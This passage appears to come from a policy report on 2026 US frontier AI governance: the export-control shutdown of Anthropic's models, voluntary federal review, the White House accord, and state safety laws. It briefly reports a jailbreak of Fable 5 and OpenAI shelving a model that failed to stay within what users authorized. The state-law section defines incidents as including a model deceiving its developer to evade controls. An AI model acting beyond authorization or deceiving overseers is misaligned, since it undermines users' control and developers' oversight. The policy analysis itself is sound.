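Even if the models count as controlled technology, the department can require a licence only for an export. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts, as a "deemed export" to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. American citizens and lawful permanent residents are not foreign persons.

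Suppose a Canadian engineer works for Anthropic in San Francisco and handles the weights of Fable 5. Giving her the weights probably releases the technology, so the company could need a licence. Rozenshtein thinks weights are the best fit for export controls, although he notes that such a rule might exclude the researchers needed to fix the problem. Now suppose another Canadian, who lives in Seattle, and her brother in Toronto each ask Fable 5 the same question. They receive answers, but not the weights or the source code. The order covered all three people, but the engineer is the only one the law clearly reaches.

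The department's guidance makes it hard to treat an answer as a release. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which the department explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Mayer Brown adds three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that the industry has long relied on. Under those opinions, using software over the internet is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. The bill suggests that many lawmakers thought the department lacked this power, though Congress sometimes passes laws to confirm powers that agencies already claim.

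Commerce's best argument is that some of the models' answers could themselves be controlled "technology." Rozenshtein points out that the regulations define this term to include information needed to develop or use other controlled items, such as software for cyberattacks. A working exploit might qualify, and the user plainly receives it. This is a plausible ground for controlling dangerous answers, but most of Fable 5's answers have nothing to do with cyberattacks. To justify blocking all of them, the department would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest, which was in dispute. Lutnick's letter also named the models themselves and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone build.

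Commerce could argue instead that access gradually gives the technology away, because a foreign company could train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review compares distillation to reverse engineering. The deemed-export rule does not cover object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. If the possibility of reverse engineering does not make sharing object code a controlled release, the possibility of distillation probably does not make providing an answer one either. The comparison would be less persuasive if distillation proved much easier than reverse engineering.

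Anthropic has a possible defence in 15 C.F.R. 734.7, which exempts published software that is already widely available. Hundreds of millions of people could use Fable 5, but none of them could download it. A lawyer could also argue, in the alternative, that answering a prompt does not release a model, but that would make it harder to argue that answering billions of prompts publishes it. The exemption suits Mythos 5 even less, because only a small group had access. A developer that let anyone download its weights would have a much stronger claim, so the exemption may give the most protection to releases that nobody can reverse.

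Rozenshtein calls the order's legal basis plausible, while the Harvard Law Review calls it novel and uncertain. Rozenshtein also doubts that remote use of a model is an export, so the two views are closer than they sound. Commerce seems to have a strong claim over weights, an arguable claim over some dangerous answers, and a weak claim over all foreign use, which the shutdown depended on.

The department had a more orderly option. Mayer Brown suggests it could use a temporary export-control category, called 0Y521, to publish technical thresholds that apply to every developer. Companies would then know which models concern the government, but the thresholds would not settle whether remote use is an export.

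### The lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, filed *Legion Legaltech, Corp. v. United States* in federal court in Washington on June 23. It built its product on Anthropic's models, and its development team included Canadians working in Canada. Legion asked the court to strike down the order and to suspend it during the case. It argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Administrative Procedure Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic did not join the suit.

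A week after Legion sued, Lutnick withdrew the order. Sawicki (2026) reported on July 7, in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, that Legion had then voluntarily dropped the case. No judge had decided whether the order was lawful, and no later case appears to have settled the question by December 2026. The department can therefore make the same claim again. An 18-day order can do a lot of damage and still end before a court decides whether it is lawful. The developer with the most at stake may also prefer to negotiate with the officials who can restore its product.

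Two rulings in Anthropic's separate litigation with the Pentagon, neither of them on export controls, give mixed signals about how judges might rule. After the company refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, the Pentagon designated it a "supply-chain risk". *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August a federal judge in California called that designation "unlawful retaliation". In September a divided appeals court in Washington accepted the Pentagon's national-security reasons for excluding the company's models, as Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reports.

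The Pentagon dispute also led some observers to suspect that the June order was a punishment. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber capabilities. But the Commerce Department lifted the order within three weeks, and the administration soon pressured OpenAI as well. The public evidence does not establish the motive, and Commerce could not easily rebut the suspicion without a published standard.

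### What the procedure lacked

If the jailbreak had been as serious as Sacks said, advance public notice could have given attackers time to use it. A law for dangerous releases probably needs a way to act within hours, and the June order took a hosted model offline that quickly. The order's procedural failings became harder to excuse as the days passed.

Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic had no published criteria to compare it against. The House members asked Lutnick whether other public models had the same capability and whether the department had judged all of them by the same standard. Those questions matter to every developer, because a company cannot design safeguards to meet a threshold it does not know. The members also asked what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted.

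Anthropic seems to have had some private warning, since officials say they had asked it to act. But the company says that by June 12 it had received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. Its customers had no warning. A short written notice with the technical findings attached would have let Anthropic answer the allegation or fix the problem before the deadline.

Anthropic then had to argue its case in private to the department that had issued the order. When a company applies for an ordinary export licence, the State, Defense and Energy departments review the application, but Kessler said an is-informed letter does not need their formal approval. An emergency law could let officials act first and require a hearing before an independent panel a few days later. Officials could then act as quickly as they did in June, and the panel would have a chance to correct a mistake.

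The order had no end date. A fixed expiry date would have forced the department to renew the order with fresh evidence or let it lapse. Anthropic could apply for licences, but individual licences are poorly suited to a product with hundreds of millions of users. The withdrawal letter set no criteria for a new order and offered no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal, as Spencer Fane points out.

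The order was also much broader than the problem. The reported jailbreak concerned Fable 5, yet the order also removed Mythos 5 from organizations using it to defend their systems. Lutnick's June 26 letter exempted approved partners and Anthropic's foreign employees, and he could have included those exemptions in the first order. For Fable 5, he could have required Anthropic to block the reported technique by a certain date and threatened a shutdown only if it missed the deadline.

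### Anthropic's case for a statute

In its June 12 statement, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It said the order did not meet that standard.

The company had taken a similar position two days before the order, when Amodei called for mandatory testing by a qualified third party, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other risks. Rozenshtein quotes him as saying the government should have the power to "block or deter deployment" of a model with unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. On June 30 the company added that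 the rules should apply equally to all frontier developers.

A large developer can afford tests that might burden a smaller rival, so Anthropic's support does not prove that such a law would be good for everyone. Its proposal leaves the hardest choices to Congress, including who would qualify as a tester and how much risk is unacceptable. But Anthropic, the company most affected by the order, was asking for a law under which the government could still have stopped its model.

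Kessler expected the government to develop more rules for frontier releases, but he told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". For now, he pointed developers to the voluntary review in the president's June executive order. He said companies that did not follow it now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models.

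## Voluntary federal review: the June executive order, GPT-5.6 and the September accord

The voluntary review that Kessler recommended to developers comes from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed ten days before the export-control order against Anthropic. Developers may give federal officials early access to their most capable models, but no law requires them to. Before officials had finished writing the review procedure, the government asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, and the company delayed the model's public launch by 13 days. Critics on the left and the right now say the arrangement is effectively licensing.

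### What the June order asks for

Trump had planned to sign a more extensive order on May 21. He rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR.

The final text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) consults White House and cybersecurity officials, then decides which models qualify. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would apparently not be covered.

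The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the order, a developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as covered. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days. The developer and the government then together choose "trusted partners", who receive the model early to help them protect critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, and the order doesn't limit how long the public then has to wait. If a developer gives officials a model on September 1 and they use the full 30 days, the partners receive it on October 1, but the public could get it much later. GPT-5.6 was held up at this partners-only stage.

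The order also deals with defence. The Treasury Department was to set up a clearinghouse, with volunteers from industry, to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. The Department of Homeland Security was to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. Both measures address problems seen in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, where patches came slowly and most small organizations had no access. But an executive order cannot appropriate money, so this work depends on funding from Congress.

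The order also includes a disclaimer that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The disclaimer limits only that section, and a later clause preserves all existing agency powers under other laws. The Commerce Department therefore did not violate the order when it used export controls against Anthropic, although a developer who read the disclaimer could reasonably have expected something different. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company could not sue over the disclaimer or the 30-day limit.

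### The 13-day delay of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26, but that day it launched only a limited preview. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities, and that "at their request" it was starting with a small group of trusted partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. Chief executive Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the company was working with officials to reach general availability as fast as it could. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, and OpenAI released the model publicly the next day.

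OpenAI's statements show that it changed its plans at the government's request, but not that officials approved each customer. That claim comes from a report in The Information, a technology news site. The blogger thezvi, in *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, relays its account that Altman told staff on June 25 that the government would approve access customer by customer. OpenAI's public statement is consistent with this, but also with officials seeing the list and having no veto. Axios' phrase "green light" suggests that OpenAI was waiting for an answer, but does not show that the company legally needed one.

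On June 29, Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took the request to OpenAI as showing that the government had not singled out Anthropic. The request is good evidence against the simplest version of that suspicion, because OpenAI received it even though it had signed a contract with the Pentagon for classified work while Anthropic was fighting the department. But the government treated the two companies very differently. Commerce threatened Anthropic with criminal penalties over models the company had already released, whereas OpenAI received a request before its launch.

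Altman later called the review "a very productive process", according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026). OpenAI will need the goodwill of the same officials for its next model, so his praise is weak evidence that the process worked well. He also spoke of making it better "next time", which suggests he expected to go through it again. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat who wants mandatory reviews, complained of "far too much confusion" about the process.

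The public accounts don't explain what officials tested during the 13 days or what persuaded them to stop objecting. CAISI could not provide these details because its public reports were on hold while agencies carried out the June order, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The classified threshold was not due until August 1, so OpenAI probably had no fixed standard to meet.

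The delay may still have helped defenders. If they need three months to patch the flaws that a new model finds, a 13-day head start removes about a seventh of the time in which attackers could use the model against unpatched software. That benefit depends on the partners spending those days on repairs and on attackers having no equally capable model. Meanwhile, everyone outside the preview, including other defenders, went without GPT-5.6.

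### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on August 3 that it had completed the framework on time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On August 4, officials went through the final version with invited companies, which agreed to it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). The administration told the companies that it did not plan to publish the document, and it had not done so by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Most of what outsiders know therefore comes from unnamed people who heard the briefings.

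Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gives the fullest account of the framework. The framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer does not release, that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. People briefed on the meetings said it did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". The NSA's classified threshold might make the definition more precise, but the June order lets officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". Many companies with less advanced systems will probably fall outside the framework.

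During the 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment, few employees can use it, and detailed logs record who does. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the ones they planned to release. Tests of a nearly finished model are more informative, since later training and safeguards can change how it behaves. But by then the company may have set a launch date and promised the model to customers, which makes a bad result harder to act on.

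The June order has the NSA director decide which models are covered, but officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review. The published accounts do not identify anyone with the final say over when a model can move from trusted partners to the public. The accounts also leave open who counts as a trusted partner. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify, which matters to Britain because its AI Security Institute lost access to Anthropic's models during the June shutdown.

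The framework excludes open models and states that it does not restrict them after release. Nvidia employees attended the August meetings. The company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who advocates open models, had met Trump and Commerce Secretary Lutnick the week before. That timing does not show that he obtained the exclusion. There are policy arguments for it, such as the concern that a review would slow American open models while Chinese companies kept publishing theirs.

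Still, excluding open models means that officials don't review the models a developer can't withdraw after release. This gap in review is small for now, because the best open models trail the best closed ones by several months and might not count as state-of-the-art anyway. It would become serious if an open model took the lead or if a leading company published its weights.

Secrecy may also discourage developers from taking part. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports industry concern that companies left out of the briefing will not volunteer for a review they know little about.

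### Whether this amounts to licensing

In an ordinary licensing system, a company must get official approval before it acts and faces a penalty if it doesn't. The June order makes none of this compulsory. The Center for American Progress argues that the government's actions have created such a system anyway. Commerce forced Anthropic's models offline, OpenAI accepted a request two weeks later, and every other developer could see what might happen if it refused. Spencer Fane similarly concludes that the threat of criminal penalties made the framework "coercive in practice".

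Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has made the same charge as the administration's political opponents. He told Semafor that the administration was "concocting" a "de facto licensing regime". He expected it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than anything the Biden administration had done.

The best evidence for the charge is that Kessler, in a July warning to companies outside the voluntary review, publicly linked the review to the power used against Anthropic. Without that warning, critics could show only that OpenAI complied soon after the government punished Anthropic.

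The administration maintains that the order's provisions are voluntary. Axios notes that Trump, unlike Biden, has not invoked the Defense Production Act. Republicans and the industry criticized Biden's use of it as overreach. Companies also have their own reasons to cooperate. Federal testers may find dangerous flaws, and a developer that has worked with the government is in a better position if something goes wrong. OpenAI might have agreed to a short delay for these reasons even if Commerce had never acted against Anthropic, so its compliance alone does not prove coercion.

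A developer's refusal would be more informative. Anthropic reportedly refused to fix or withdraw Fable 5 before the June order, which supports the critics. But no developer is publicly known to have refused a request since the administration completed the framework in August, so it is uncertain whether Commerce would punish a refusal or whether a court would allow the punishment.

The charge fits the few companies that build the leading closed models, which had good reason in June and July to think they needed officials' consent for a major release. It fits the rest of the industry poorly, since the framework leaves out open models and probably many smaller developers. The word "licensing" also makes the arrangement sound more orderly than it is. An applicant for an ordinary licence can usually read the rules and expect a formal decision, while OpenAI had no published rules to consult as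 it waited to launch GPT-5.6.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants federal legislation, makes a stronger claim in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, which asserts that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". "Unspecified criteria" is well supported, but "regularly preventing" goes beyond the public record, which contains only the Anthropic and OpenAI cases. There may have been other requests, since private ones become public only if somebody discloses them. Without further cases, it is more accurate to say that the government has interrupted one release and delayed another.

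The Center for American Progress is also worried about favouritism. In one of its hypothetical cases, an administration secretly gives a new model to the Republican National Committee before an election but not to the Democratic National Committee. In another, it holds back one company's model while clearing a model from a competitor in which the president's family has invested. The think tank concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. The risk of favouritism is still a good reason to publish the procedure, because under secret rules outsiders cannot detect favouritism and an administration that treats every company fairly cannot easily prove it.

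### The case for voluntary review

Supporters of voluntary review can point to its speed. Agencies wrote the framework in 60 days, while Congress has failed to pass a comprehensive AI safety law after years of trying. The government also got its GPT-5.6 delay immediately, without a hearing or a new regulation. A statute would take much longer to pass, and its procedures could slow each later review. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that in September Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. BGR calls the framework "a workable starting point", but acknowledges that some people may dislike the 30-day window.

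There are good reasons to keep the tests secret. A public benchmark could show attackers which techniques worry the government most, and developers could train their models to score just below the threshold. If testers use a model to find flaws in real software, publishing the results before the flaws are fixed would endanger the software's users.

These reasons do not apply to the procedure, because attackers gain little from knowing how long a review may last, which official makes the decision, or how a developer can challenge it. The June order classified the benchmarking process but not the framework. When Axios asked about publication, a White House official replied only that the administration would not necessarily "broadcast" unclassified material to everyone.

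Voluntary review also lets officials raise the threshold as ordinary models become more capable, or change the tests when a new danger appears, without waiting for Congress. But officials can tighten the conditions just as quickly, and a company that cannot see the conditions has trouble planning a launch. The next president could revoke the arrangement on the first day in office, as Trump did with Biden's order.

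Congress could preserve most of these advantages in a statute that sets the time limits and names the official in charge but leaves the classified tests and the threshold to the agencies. The administration's reasons are therefore better arguments against writing technical details into law than against having a law.

### The September accord

On September 29, Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for artificial intelligence. The heads of Microsoft and other technology companies attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

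The accord concerns how companies supervise themselves. Each signatory agrees to monitor its models, both in training and in use, for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats, and to prevent the models from hacking into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work. An outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. None of these commitments gives the government the right to examine a model or delay its release.

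Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. The signatories promised to meet and develop standards together, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the agreement does not establish a common auditor or a single testing method.

The auditor assesses whether a company's controls "are operating as intended", according to the accord's text as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. A company could therefore pass the audit with a filter that blocks only half of all requests for help with cyberattacks, if its engineers designed it to block half. An auditor would need an outside standard to judge whether the controls were good enough. The text says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

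The administration then created an office to coordinate its policy. On October 4, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" drawn from several agencies, with 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The report is therefore due around February 1, 2027. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci*, a Czech news report.

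Members of the task force met the signatories on December 3 and set dates for the main commitments. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the White House's account:

| Commitment | Date |
|---|---|
| Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | December 31, 2026 |
| Announce a process for controls that monitor models | December 31, 2026 |
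| Have minimum internal standards for those controls | January 31, 2027 |
| Hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | January 31, 2027 (an aim) |

More than two months after the signing, the announced progress consisted mostly of deadlines. These deadlines make the accord easier to check, because anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired its auditor. The auditor's findings will be harder to learn, since the reports go to the company's own board. Congress would learn much more if the companies published the reports.

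### Delays that OpenAI chose

OpenAI also limited access to models on its own initiative that autumn. Its Preparedness Framework, an internal safety policy, ranks how dangerous a model's capabilities are. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. It began releasing the model on September 3 but reserved the full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Most customers could use Astra for other work, whereas the June export-control order had cut off every use of Anthropic's models.

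Later that month, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what users authorized it to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The published accounts attribute both decisions to OpenAI and mention no government request. Officials may have examined the models under the confidential framework, so outsiders cannot rule out some federal influence.

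These decisions affect estimates of how much delay a release law would cause. If a law had required OpenAI to hold GPT-6.1 Astra until it passed the same tests, it would have added no delay and no extra protection, because the company was going to wait anyway. But Altman said that OpenAI had been ready for an open launch of GPT-5.6, so the government's request seems to account for all 13 days of that delay.

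OpenAI chose to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, but it can rewrite its own policy, and a competitor with an equally dangerous model may apply a looser one. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to shelve the model, because customers are unlikely to trust a model that exceeds its instructions. It would have less reason to hold back a model that served its customers well but also helped criminals attack other people.

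## State frontier laws and the dispute over federal preemption

OpenAI can rewrite its own safety policy, but California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest developers to publish one and let the state fine them for breaking it. California's law took effect in January 2026. New York's follows in January 2027, and Illinois's takes effect in stages through January 2028. None of the three lets a state stop a release. The Trump administration and much of the technology industry want a single national standard, but federal attempts since 2025 to displace state AI laws have not overturned any of the three.

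### What the three laws require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, effective January 1, 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law that December. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version on March 27, 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 was signed on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

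All three laws apply to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most duties fall on "large frontier developers", whose revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A smaller company that trains such a model must still publish basic information about it and report serious incidents, but the main penalty clauses name only large developers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank study of laws and bills up to June 2026, counted only three models above the threshold in Epoch AI's estimates, all from xAI and OpenAI. Developers seldom publish their training compute, so the true number is probably higher.

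The laws address catastrophic risk. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. New York and Illinois use almost the same definition.

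That definition seems to leave out many of the attacks that worried Anthropic when it limited Mythos Preview. A criminal who directs a model through each step of a cyberattack is overseeing it, so the attack might not count, no matter how much damage it did.

A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it tests for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it protects its weights, and how it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. It must review the framework every year. When it launches a new model, it must also publish a report summarizing its risk assessments and any role outside evaluators played. The developer also sends the state confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

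Developers must also report "critical safety incidents". These include deaths or injuries caused by the theft of weights or the loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count, even if nobody is hurt. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three laws give the developer 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority. The ordinary deadlines differ, as do the penalties and audits, in the final texts from California, the New York State Senate (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*:

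| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main start dates | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 for company filings; January 1, 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Published safety framework | Required | Required | Required |
| Ordinary incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
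| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Power to stop a release | None | None | None |

Legislators in California and New York had considered mandatory outside reviews but dropped them. In Illinois, the developer chooses and pays its auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor examines whether the developer has followed the law and how good its internal controls are, but doesn't have to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days, so outsiders will learn more than they can under the September accord, which has auditors report to the company's board.

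### Why none of them can stop a release

SB 1047, an earlier California bill, would have required developers to be able to shut down a dangerous model completely. This requirement was one of the bill's most disputed provisions, and Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. CSIS found nothing similar in the newer frontier bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan.

New York and Illinois prohibit a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement and has paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement mainly covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and neither law provides for rejecting it because a model is dangerous, so the requirement is not a safety licence. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees. A year of those fines comes to $365,000, less than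 0.1 percent of the revenue of even the smallest company that has to file.

The duty to follow a published framework matters more for release decisions. A developer might promise not to release a model that can help make biological weapons until its safeguards pass a certain test. If it releases the model before then, the state attorney general can sue for a penalty. But the developer can weaken the promise first, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The laws don't set a minimum safety standard that the promise has to meet.

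SB 53 was already in force when the Commerce Department issued its export-control order against Anthropic in June, but state law provided no alternative to that order. Assuming Fable 5 exceeded the compute threshold, Anthropic had to publish summaries of its risk assessments, but California could not have delayed the launch. The jailbreak that Amazon's researchers found probably would not have counted as a critical safety incident, because nobody was hurt and the model had not deceived its developer.

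### Ceiling, floor and conflict preemption

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. Congress can also state in a law how much room it leaves the states. Suppose Illinois requires yearly audits and Congress then passes a frontier law that requires none.

If Congress sets a ceiling, Illinois loses its audits because states cannot go beyond the federal requirements. Illinois keeps them under a federal floor, which displaces only weaker state rules.

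A floor is easy to apply to audits but harder to apply to some other rules. If federal law gave developers 15 days to report a long list of incidents, and a state gave them 72 hours to report a shorter list, somebody would have to decide which rule protects the public more, and the answer isn't obvious.

If Congress says nothing about state law, courts apply conflict preemption. They first ask whether a company can obey both laws. A developer can do so by hiring an auditor, so the Illinois audit requirement passes that test. A court can still strike down a state rule that obstructs Congress's goals. Developers could argue that Congress left out audits on purpose to keep costs down, and Illinois could answer that Congress had not dealt with the subject. The outcome would depend on the wording and history of the federal law.

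The state laws also specify when federal compliance can replace state compliance. California and New York may let a developer meet their incident-reporting rules by following a federal standard at least as strict, although New York still requires copies of the reports. Illinois allows a broader substitution, but only if the federal standard also requires equivalent independent audits, and the federal law in the example would not qualify.

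### The federal attempts to displace state law

In 2025, Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into a budget bill. Of the attempts at federal preemption, this one could have done the most, because as part of a statute it could have blocked state laws directly. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that it would have stopped states from enforcing many laws that restrict AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. A compromise would have cut the moratorium to five years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove it from the bill, so it never had legal force.

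President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, which told the attorney general to create a task force whose sole responsibility is to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports. It binds federal agencies, but the law firm Baker Botts points out that it does not itself preempt, repeal or invalidate any state law. Before a state law is blocked under the order's process, the Commerce Department has to refer it to the task force, the Justice Department has to sue, and a court has to issue an injunction. The funding condition could pressure a state sooner, without any ruling that its law is invalid.

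On March 20, 2026, the White House published a legislative framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would override burdensome state AI laws. CSIS describes it as a lean document intended to displace existing and future state measures. Its recommendations have no legal force unless Congress enacts them.

On July 1, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. The FTC argues in the statement that federal law implicitly preempts a state law like Colorado's AI Act to the extent that the state law conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. Even a final statement would only explain how the FTC reads the law, and a court could disagree. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group, told the FTC that the agency has no authority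 to preempt state law. By late November, the statement was still a proposal.

The FTC's argument also fits the frontier laws poorly. Colorado's original act addressed discrimination by automated systems, a subject federal agencies already have rules on. Congress has passed no comparable scheme for the catastrophic risks of frontier models, so it is hard to identify federal rules that SB 53 would conflict with.

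As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled that any of these federal actions displaces a state AI law. The closest test was in Colorado, where xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over the state's act. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes how the Justice Department joined the suit, and the state agreed not to enforce the act against xAI while a request for an injunction was pending. On May 14, before the court ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices. EPIC said the new version removed many important safety and testing requirements. Legislators may have weakened the act partly because of the lawsuit, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

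xAI has challenged a separate California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. On March 5, 2026, a court refused to suspend that law during the case because the company had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). The ruling has some relevance to SB 53, which also requires companies to publish information. Manatt's *The Coming AI Preemption War* expects the task force to challenge SB 53 as compelled speech under the First Amendment. But the ruling was preliminary and concerned a different law, so it doesn't settle whether SB 53 would survive such a challenge.

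### The case for one national rule

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, wants one standard for all 50 states. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the group counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. The group claims, based on its own assumptions, that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035.

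Its chief executive, Matt Schruers, made the argument at a December 1 panel covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). He said that states could define AI products differently and that the cost of complying with inconsistent rules falls especially hard on small businesses, some of which might withdraw from difficult states. As an example, he cited online safety law, where some states require companies to verify users' ages but also restrict the personal information needed to do so.

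These complaints are reasonable about state technology law in general, but they apply less to the three frontier laws. The 131 enacted laws cover every kind of AI regulation. A small business that uses somebody else's model has no duties under SB 53, RAISE or SB 315, and the most expensive duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The three laws also contain no contradiction like the one over age verification.

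A developer can obey all three states' laws by following the strictest version of each rule. It can write one framework detailed enough for New York, report incidents to all three states within 72 hours, commission a yearly audit, and file its company information in New York and Illinois. None of those steps would violate another state's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common regulatory template, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says New York's amendments brought its law closer to California's and could ease compliance.

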